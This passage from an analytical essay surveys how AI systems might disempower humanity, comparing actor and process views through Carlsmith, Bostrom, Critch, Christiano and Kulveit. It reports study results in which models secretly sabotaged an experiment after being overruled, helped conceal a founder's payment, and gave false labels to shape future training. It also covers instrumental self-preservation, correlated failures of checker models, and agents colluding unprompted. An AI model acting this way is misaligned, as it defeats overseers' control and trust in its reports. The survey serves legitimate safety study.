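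More varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely. A trick that suits one kind of task gets no reward on the others, but working out what the grader rewards can help with almost all of them. *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

If this is right, selection pressure could create the goals that people who hold the actor view fear, even if no engineer chose them.

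### Sabotage, fraud and false labels

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from six companies in simulated workplaces and looked for harmful conduct. The models were recent at the time, but several of the companies have since released stronger ones. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models, so the failure rates do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use and cannot be used to rank the models.

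In one scenario, a model working at an AI company had objected to an experiment, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 secretly sabotaged it once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, but each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. With so few runs, Gemini's true rate of secret sabotage in this scenario could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real company.

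Another scenario involved a founder who was hiding a payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to help conceal it in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1. This conduct fits the tool view, because the founder's goal explains it better than any goal of the models' own. But in one run GPT-5.5 helped the founder mislead investors and later warned them, after the founder had told it to stop taking actions. GPT-5.5 thus served opposite ends in a single run, which is closer to the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues describe.

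AI companies use models to judge the conduct of other models, and can use these judgements in training. In the most informative test, Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview answered incorrectly 86% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74% of the time when they learned that the correct answer would help train future models not to refuse. The rates fell to 17% and 3% when the correct answer would instead strengthen such refusals.

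Only the label's effect had changed, so this resembles the experiment in which the cheese moves to the other side. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the models were acting to affect future training. Error rates for models from other companies ranged from 1% to 14%, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as important.

A clearer definition of "comply" cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 76% of cases, mostly because it refused. Refusing is permitted and honest, though it also keeps the correct answer out of the training data, so the model may have been pursuing the same aim in a more acceptable way. Opus 4.8, by contrast, returned the correct label 92% of the time when given the clearer definition, which suggests that a precise instruction could usually override its preference.

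### An assigned task or a lasting goal?

An agent that spends three days repairing a program has to keep track of its task, recover from mistakes and ignore distractions. The tests with blocks and mazes measure simple versions of these skills, and the research on incoherence is about what goes wrong as tasks get longer. But the user chose the goal, and the agent may drop it once the program works. Even if millions of agents carried out such tasks perfectly, the purposes of their users or the competition between them might still explain what happened to society.

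The actor view requires AI systems to have goals that persist across tasks, or that many copies at least share, and that still guide them when their users want something else. An assigned task can serve as such a goal only if it is very broad and lasts a long time. The budget system in the twenty-year country, for example, had one continuous job, so a mistaken idea of a good budget could shape its decisions for years. The skills needed for long tasks would then make the mistake more dangerous.

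Reward-seeking meets part of this requirement, because the late version of o3 followed the grader in several kinds of task. But a model that values a high score for its own sake may care only about its current task, while one that seeks a high score to avoid being retrained has a reason to think further ahead. Højmark and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish these two kinds of model, because both do what they think the grader rewards.

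The false labels come closer, since they concern how future models will behave after the current task ends. They also show that copies of a model can favor the same outcome without a shared memory or plan. If a company used Opus 4.8 to label 10,000 similar refusals under the original instructions, about 7,400 of the labels would be wrong at the measured rate. All of these errors would tend to protect such refusals in future models, even though each copy had seen only one transcript.

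## How could an AI system's own goals decide the outcome?

When copies of Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled refusals, they favoured the same future without planning together, but the most they could do was distort some training data. For an AI system's goals to decide what happens to a whole society, the system also needs enough power to get its way. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

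1. Capable AI systems will have lasting goals of their own.
2. Those goals will differ from what people want.
3. Systems with such goals will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. One system, or a coalition of systems, will be far enough ahead to prevail over everyone else.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained which goals an intelligent machine could have and why it might seek power, without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did make an estimate. Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about AI built by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

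0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith gives his two lowest probabilities to the claims that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. They think if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, everyone will die. A Lawfare review objects that they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

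### Agents or services?

Carlsmith focuses on systems that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. Companies have a strong reason to build them, because selling a product or running an experiment takes this kind of planning. Systems might also develop this ability without their developers intending it.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI can instead be a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and computing power and then stops. One service might translate contracts while another designs chips. AI research could work the same way, with some services proposing training methods and others testing them, so AI could improve quickly without any single system improving itself. Together the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent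 could do, but none would need a goal that outlasted its task.

Carlsmith replies that people can assemble a planner from parts that don't plan. For example, a company could automate its chief executive's job with four services. One writes business plans, another predicts what each plan would earn, a third predicts whether human judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The assembled system pursues higher earnings by acceptable means, even though no single service does.

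This shows that a collection of services can have a goal, though here the company chose it. The design also lets a person step in at certain points, for example between choosing a plan and carrying it out. Carlsmith expects companies to remove that person as the services get faster, much as the boards in the twenty-year country dropped their reviews. Drexler's services are therefore most likely to stay bounded where competition is weak.

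### Why the goals might be wrong

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a goal the system pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a system could have that skill without caring about morality. This is his answer to the objection that a truly intelligent being would discover what is morally right and do it. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

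Both versions describe what is possible without showing which goals developers will actually produce. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will get the goals wrong because they grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. They compare training to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food. This gave them a taste for sweetness, and people now make sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

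An obvious weakness of the comparison is that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce particular goals, and they can test a model and retrain it when it behaves badly. Carlsmith answers that retraining may hide the problem. A model that developers penalise for lying may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid lies they can detect, and their tests might not distinguish the two.

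An AI's goals can also differ from ours without being dangerous. As Carlsmith notes, a cleaning robot doesn't need to share its owner's politics, and a system could be safe if it shut down or asked for help whenever it met something unfamiliar. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would remake the world in a way that left no room for people. If an AI can have strange goals and still reliably refuse to seize power, developers have a much easier job than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

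### Convergent instrumental goals

Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will share many subgoals. These are convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists five:

- staying in existence
- keeping its final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

The sand-counting machine doesn't have to value its own survival to have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't count sand while it is off. Bostrom compares such subgoals to filing a tax return. Few people feel any drive to file one, but most do because it prevents trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

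According to Carlsmith, power is useful because it gives an agent more options. Suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state of the world, or stay on, which keeps nine other states within reach. If the AI's ranking of the ten states is random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite requires staying on. If staying on keeps 99 other states within reach, the chance is 99%.

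Real goals are not random, though. Developers could train a system to prefer being off whenever its owner asks, no matter how many other options it had. Carlsmith also imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This does harm, but the AI never tries to take over more computers or stop engineers from correcting it. Carlsmith accepts that training might produce systems like this, but doubts it will be easy when a system understands how gaining power would help it, because training would have to make it ignore that fact every time.

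In an OpenAI experiment, two teams of programs played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders, yet they learned to gather resources by seizing the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no direct use for, to keep them from the seekers. But nobody was trying to discourage this behavior, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems whose developers try to.

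Critics also point out that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith answers that for most people the effort isn't worth it. Few try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If that is right, how much power an AI seeks will depend partly on how easily it can gain power.

### Capability and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but technology has given them the power to change the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore divide the path to catastrophe into two steps: more capable AI systems gain power, and people then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic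 about preventing the first step, so they try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining so much power.

If the budget system in the twenty-year country had permission only to read accounts and suggest figures, for example, it could not move money, however well it planned. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend monitoring, automatic cut-offs and designs that let people reverse a system's actions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

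The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against a much more capable adversary. It compares them to a good password, which keeps out ordinary criminals but not a state intelligence service. Intelligence services know this, so besides securing their computers, they check that their staff aren't working for the enemy. The comparison is apt only if AI becomes far better than people at getting around defences. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, because people will have AI to help them.

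Carlsmith describes how AI could gain power without breaking through any defences. He imagines chimpanzees that could design vaccines, win elections and make fortunes for people who gave them the right incentives. People would try to contain them, but in a pandemic someone would give them a laboratory, and politicians who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it. The chimpanzees would then have real influence, and some might find chances to take more.

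This is a more convincing route from capability to power than a break-in, but it depends on the competition central to the process view. The chimpanzees' goals would explain how they used their power, but not why people gave it to them.

### A decisive advantage

A powerful system may still have powerful rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate the world. Drexler objected that even an extraordinary ability doesn't give its owner such a lead if others have it too. An AI that could break into any of today's computers might fail against computers whose security flaws an equally capable AI had already fixed.

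Carlsmith agrees that an AI's success depends on its opposition as well as its own ability, but argues that humanity could lose power to many AI systems as easily as to one. Chimpanzees, for example, have no say in how people run the world, even though no single person or institution rules it. A catastrophe could therefore happen even if no single system had a decisive advantage. But if the AI systems have conflicting goals, the outcome may match none of those goals, just as no boat owner on the lake wanted a smaller catch. The systems' goals would decide the outcome only if the systems worked together or had similar goals.

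### When do many systems count as one actor?

Software can copy itself and exchange memories, so it is often unclear what counts as a single AI. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it may be better to count such agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. A million programs with the goal of bringing about the same state of the world would then count as one agent spread across many machines.

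Identical programs can have conflicting goals. Copies of a model that all aim to fill the world with as many paperclips as possible have no reason to fight, but copies that each aim for a high score for themselves can become rivals when they need something only one of them can have. Reward-seeking copies of o3 could therefore behave alike without being a single actor.

Orseau and colleagues' comparison can also help determine whether many AI systems count as one actor. They do to the extent that a single shared goal predicts their behavior better than a separate goal for each. Signs of a shared goal would include copies dividing up work, or accepting a loss for themselves when this helps the group. A group might count as one actor on some issues but not on others, as states do.

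### A hundred thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1% chance of acting on a harmful aim this year. On average, 1,000 copies will do so, whether or not their chances are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The probability that a majority acts on a harmful aim is then less than 10⁻⁷⁰˒⁰⁰⁰.

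If the chances are fully correlated, all 100,000 copies act together 1% of the time, and none acts the other 99%. Even a small shared risk greatly changes the result. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a common cause makes every copy act, and otherwise each copy has an independent chance of acting of about 0.9%. Each copy's total risk is still 1%, and the correlation between any two copies is only about 0.1.

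| How the copies' chances are related | Most likely result | Chance that a majority acts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 1,000 copies act | Practically zero |
| Slightly correlated | About 900 copies act | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fully correlated | No copies act | 1 in 100 |

If the copies' behavior is slightly correlated, almost all the risk of a majority acting comes from the common cause, so making each copy individually more reliable would hardly reduce that risk.

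Independent failures are also easier to notice. A company with about 1,000 misbehaving copies would probably catch some of them and could withdraw the model. If the failures were fully correlated, the company would usually see nothing wrong until every copy misbehaved at once. Still, 1,000 copies could do great damage if they ran power stations or banks, and 100,000 copies that acted at once without a plan might get in one another's way.

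### What makes copies act alike?

Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. A single input, such as a sentence in a widely read news story, might therefore trigger the same behavior in every copy that reads it. But copies usually receive different inputs, and their word choice is partly random. In the sabotage test by Lynch and colleagues, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved differently in the same scenario.

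Different models can also behave alike because their developers trained them on similar data with similar methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree only a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

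Some of this agreement may have arisen because certain wrong answers are plausible, and models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same goals. The finding is more worrying for companies that use one model to check another. Suppose the model doing the work and the model checking it each have a 1% chance of acting on the same harmful aim. Both would do so once in 10,000 cases if the chances were independent, but once in 100 if they were fully correlated, in which case the checker would add no protection.

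AI systems that would otherwise fail separately could fail together if they communicate. Gradient Institute reports that in 2026, AI agents in leading laboratories found one another and began working together without explicit instructions, although each was supposed to work alone. This does not show that the agents had a harmful aim. Communication might also make systems safer if one agent reported another. Drexler argued that operators can make collusion difficult by using systems with different training, information and tasks, and by limiting how they communicate.

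### Speed, concentration and coordination

For the actor view to explain the whole outcome, AI systems would have to become powerful faster than people could respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap:

gap = what AI systems can do − what people can control

It warns that a growing gap doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate. A city's fire brigade can be good enough even if the number of buildings grows faster than the number of firefighters. The actor view depends on whether AI overwhelms people's defences before they can improve them.

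The speed of AI progress also affects how large an advantage a lead gives. Suppose we could measure capability on a single scale, and the leading AI's score doubled every year. A rival six months behind would have about 71% of the leader's score. If the score doubled every month, the same rival would have less than 2%. Carlsmith thinks that AI could disempower humanity without such rapid growth. But slower growth would give rivals and governments more time to influence events, so the AI's goals would explain less of the result.

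Power would also have to be concentrated in one system, or in several with compatible goals. If ten AI systems with conflicting goals each controlled a tenth of a country's computers and weapons, none could easily impose its goals on the rest. But power could be concentrated without AI running most of the economy. The AI Futures Project argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption by hospitals or factories would offer little protection.

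Finally, unless one system could prevail alone, the AI systems would have to coordinate even when some could gain by betraying the rest. For example, people might offer to keep running any system that reported the others. Bostrom suggests that AI systems might keep agreements better than people do, because an AI could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect its workings to confirm this. A coalition of systems that began with different goals could then act like a single agent.

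If all these conditions held, changing the AI's goals would change the future. Giving the systems in the twenty-year country a lasting concern for citizens' influence would have preserved that influence, whereas replacing the agents in Critch's robust processes makes no difference. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a widespread belief among those who fear superintelligence that once people activate an unaligned one, they can never regain control of it or change its goals. If that belief is correct, the system's goals would explain what happened afterwards, but a historian would still have to study the companies and governments that were competing to be first to explain why anyone activated it.

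## How could people lose influence without any AI seeking power?

People could lose control of their society to AI systems that never try to take it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one way this might happen in the first half of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), where the trouble comes from machines that are extremely good at reaching whatever goals people can measure.

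Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep those that work. Trial and error works much less well for helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because nobody can quickly check whether his answer is right. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals they can measure and goals they can't.

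To illustrate one of Christiano's examples with invented numbers, suppose a police force asks an AI system to reduce reported burglaries, and victims report half of all burglaries. An hour of patrolling prevents one burglary, which removes half a report on average. An hour spent making the report form longer discourages two victims from reporting. The longer form therefore reduces reports four times as much, though it prevents no burglaries. Officials who notice can ban long forms or measure crime by a survey instead, and Christiano expects such fixes to work until the system's methods become too complicated for people to follow. Officials then rely on other AI systems to find flaws, but they also have to judge those systems by something they can measure.

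Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a time, and the loss of control looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Reform movements arise but aim at the wrong targets, and any state that slows AI down falls behind economically and militarily.

No machine in Christiano's story has to seek power. He presents the story as a failure of alignment, because the police wanted less crime but their system aimed to reduce reports of crime. Solving alignment would therefore prevent it. Andrew Critch doubts that aligning individual systems would be enough to keep people from losing influence.

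### The production web

Critch's main example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it decide faster, so their rivals have to use it too. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another because deals between them close faster. In time, the companies that supply materials, buildings, power and robots form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their human employees leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys very cheap goods.

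Each safeguard then fails for a different reason. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose track of them. Courts struggle to find any harm, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off. In another version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules too. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The companies finally use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need to survive.

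Critch describes the competition as a control loop. If one company slows down, faster ones take its customers and production speeds up again. He avoids calling the process an agent and thinks some processes of this kind are good. For example, he supports a proposal for private regulators to compete to find ways to make AI safe.

Such a process can also end suddenly. In Critch's "flash war", two countries deter each other with systems that detect an attack and automatically retaliate. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people decide whether to retaliate, but they have public orders to do so whenever the system reports an attack, and the war still happens. Critch accepts that we could call this an accident and that better detectors would help. But the accident kills everyone only because each country had chosen to answer threats with threats.

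One reader objected that the economies Critch describes are unrealistically efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against companies that automate everything. If careful companies take fifty years to go out of business rather than a few months, people have much more time to act.

### Why would an aligned company stop serving its owners?

In the discussion beneath Critch's essay, Christiano objected that he could not see how the story would happen if every AI did what its owner wanted. A fully automated company could join the production web, produce as much as its rivals and still hand over its profits whenever the shareholders asked. If all the machines in the company aim to benefit the shareholders, something must make them lose that aim, and Christiano could not find what that was in the story. He asked why the AI in charge would not explain to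 the board where things were heading, and why machines that could secure electricity for factories would not put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for their owners.

Critch answered that the board would already have told its AI chief executive to stop consulting it. Regular meetings keep the AI's decisions close to what the board wants, but they make the company slower than its rivals. As in the example of the twenty-year country, the board drops the meetings despite the AI's warning, because rival boards never agree to slow down together. Competition law may even hinder such an agreement. Critch considers the AI highly aligned throughout, because it did as the board asked.

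Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. If a system makes the right choice 99.99% of the time, the probability that it gets all of a million independent choices right is less than 10⁻⁴³. Some errors are therefore almost certain, but whether they together cause a disaster depends on how serious they are and whether anybody can correct them.

Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment, as is an AI that takes its owners' property and won't give it back when they ask. He thought the systems in Critch's story could have done much better for their owners, knew it, and did not care.

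Much of this disagreement is about what the meetings are for. Critch seems to picture an AI that needs a few days of human attention a year to stay on course. Such an AI is nearly aligned, and a board that skips those days is giving in to competitive pressure. Christiano seems to picture an AI that needs constant correction to stop it from harming its owners, which would mean engineers never solved alignment.

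### How much does caution cost?

Christiano's other argument was that competition is too weak to force people out, because looking after them costs so little. Suppose the world reinvests 99% of its income, while one careful owner reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. If both earn the same return, the careful owner's wealth grows at about 96% of the world's rate. By the time the world economy has grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share of it has changed by a factor of:

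10,000^(*g* − 1)

where *g* is the careful owner's growth rate divided by the world's. The formula assumes that the owner starts with a small part of the economy.

| Growth rate compared with the world's | Share kept | Growth in the owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 69% | about 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 40% | about 4,000-fold |
| 75% | 10% | 1,000-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |

Christiano estimated that the careful owner would lose about half their share, but under these assumptions the loss is less than a third. Even the owner in the bottom row becomes a hundred times richer, though their share is so small that they might be unable to defend that wealth or outbid others for land.

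Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring an advantage early on. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. A group of companies in one country starts to put efficiency above everything else. The change is too subtle to alarm either government at first, but it makes that country more productive. Eventually the other country feels threatened and lets its own companies do the same. People lose control through a series of small steps like these.

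Christiano asked why the ruthless companies would grow faster, since people who care about human welfare can also reinvest nearly all their income. Critch suggested that the parts of rival societies focused on production might cooperate better than the societies as a whole. Christiano doubted this because an American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition should eliminate such sharing. Critch had no concrete example of this cooperation, and it remains the weakest part of his case.

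His argument about speed is stronger. If a board takes a week over a decision that a rival's AI makes in a second, reviewing every decision might put a company in the bottom row of the table or lower. Christiano could answer that people don't need to review every decision an aligned AI makes. How far caution sets a company back therefore depends on how far people can safely trust a system they aren't watching.

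### Could AI systems make the deal themselves?

If the boards' problem is that they can't agree, capable AI systems might reach an agreement for them. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, argued in the same discussion that people with aligned AI could ask it to design better ways to cooperate. Even an AI that wasn't built to be especially good at cooperating would have a reason to make itself more cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. Kosoy added that the question needs more research.

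Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, applied the argument to states. An honest AI adviser would tell the leaders of the United States and China that unregulated competition was likely to kill them and everyone else. These leaders have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. A few powers produce much of the world's output, so only a few would need to agree, and each could accept slower growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman acknowledged that this would change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

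In 2021, Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance this century that rival societies would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. By 2024, according to a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he thought there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. These estimates are his personal judgements and don't come from a model or data set.

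The advisers would also have to be available in time. Companies may give up their reviews while AI is good at management but still poor at forecasting politics or negotiating treaties. Shulman himself thought the more important coordination problems would probably come earlier, among the people developing AI. Even good advice might not stop a government that expected its rival to cheat, unless each side could check what the other was doing.

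Critch therefore has to assume that caution is a serious competitive disadvantage, and that the parties will fail to agree even with AI's help. Christiano and Shulman have to assume that engineers can make AI that stays loyal when nobody is checking, and that owners will act on its warnings while they still can. If AI is only roughly loyal, and keeping it loyal takes a lot of human time, both sides would expect trouble, though Christiano would blame the AI and Critch would blame the race.

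### When the economy, culture and the state stop needing people

In Critch's story, the boards knowingly give up their oversight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens also have a kind of influence they rarely notice and could lose without anyone deciding to take it away. People steer society openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also steer it simply because it can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve people's interests, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

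Most people have money because their work is useful to someone. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national output, and household spending about 70%. As machines do more of the work, less of the income goes to workers and less of what the economy produces is for them. Automation speeds up because employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. Students and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so falling wages would be a late warning.

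Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, while losing any influence over the economy. Or machines might outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. One objection is that the machines' owners will spend the profits on human wants. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners couldn't oversee so much activity at such speed, and they cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that owners would lose it to machines.

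**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined every community that held it would tend to die out, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI that writes, recommends and passes on ideas would weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour even in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, but the character survived partly because machines reproduced it easily.

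Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights, and that it contributed to the move to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated police would be in a similar position, and its police would never refuse an order. Norway, however, remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969. Strong institutions can apparently keep a state responsive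 even when it depends less on its citizens, at least while people still run those institutions.

### How pressure spreads from one system to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between companies, the state and public opinion can spread harm as well as restrain it. People usually expect the state to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain the state. But tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both politicians and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, then earn even more under the favorable laws that result.

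Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a state that hardly depends on them. If the state also regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over how they understand the world. Giving voters more direct control would limit the state, but would leave it more exposed to whatever beliefs voters absorb from AI-made culture.

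The three systems also face similar pressure at the same time, since companies, governments and individuals all gain something by relying on AI. Checks and balances work best when one institution fails while the others are sound. Here all three might weaken together, which would make them poor checks on one another, as two copies of the same model are.

Kulveit and colleagues think all this could happen while each AI system does the job its user gave it. Critics replied, as Christiano and Shulman had to Critch, that a shareholder or minister with a loyal AI could ask it whether a proposed change would make them lose power and, if so, would reject the change out of selfishness alone. Kulveit responded that even presidents and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they lead, and have less freedom to change course than the critics assume.

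A defender of the paper offered a model in which two teams compete for a week, and the one with more power at the end survives. The first team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. The first team wins, but its members no longer control it. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. The question is fair because the model assumes that only one team can win and that keeping people in charge is a significant disadvantage, and these are the points in dispute.

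### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from AI, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her main scenario, which Jedlička (2026) summarises in *Why do we need social singularity?*, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build up together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after developers have built the AI, from managing how society adopts it and meeting people's basic needs.

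Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, while a society in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario might go on working very efficiently without serving its citizens. Preventing collapse requires institutions that can recover from shocks, but such institutions might not prevent the second outcome and could even make it last longer.

Decisive and accumulative risk can each fit either the actor view or the process view, because how fast a catastrophe happens is separate from what causes it. Critch's flash war is over almost at once, although no AI in it seeks power. An AI that did seek power might spend decades making itself useful before using any power it had gained.

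### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, so both resemble technological determinism, with society as an onlooker.

People have often resisted industrial technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise than weavers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the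 technology, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

Jedlička's main proposal is a "social singularity". The technological singularity is the supposed point at which AI advances beyond human understanding or control. A social singularity would occur when people's expectation of that point became strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology arrived. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because it led people to resist. Fisher and Severini describe the opposite effect, in which belief in AI's arrival makes companies race to build it. Jedlička allows for both effects but does not say what conditions would lead to each.

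The scenarios include resistance, so the charge that they ignore it is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protest and revolution, and propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI's authority and new democratic procedures. They expect automated surveillance and policing to make protest less effective, and countries that restrict AI to fall behind those that don't. Jedlička acknowledges their point about policing but thinks they treat it too briefly. Christiano and Critch also mention misdirected reform movements and a shutdown that would mean civil war. None of the scenarios includes an account of when resistance would succeed.

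One possible reply is that resistance has often worked because somebody needed the people resisting. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI by stopping work that the studios could not yet get done any other way. The machine-breakers had less leverage, and as Jedlička concedes, their direct impact was often short-lived. If AI can do nearly all work, a strike will cost employers very little. This reply is persuasive about late resistance but not early resistance, because workers and voters still have a great deal of leverage while AI is taking over only part of the economy. They could use that leverage to secure laws and institutions that outlast it.

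If Europe restricts AI and the rest of the world doesn't, whether that difference lasts depends on whether Europe can still defend itself and pay for what it needs. Under Dafoe's conditions for military-economic competition, Europe would have to adopt the technology or lose resources to countries that did. Otherwise, societies could remain different for a long time.

### When competition produces actors

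The actor view and the process view can both be right about the same catastrophe. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes how competition might select for AI systems that seek influence. Developers try out huge numbers of possible systems and keep those that perform well. A system that seeks influence will perform well, because good performance gets developers to keep it and customers to rely on it. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence.

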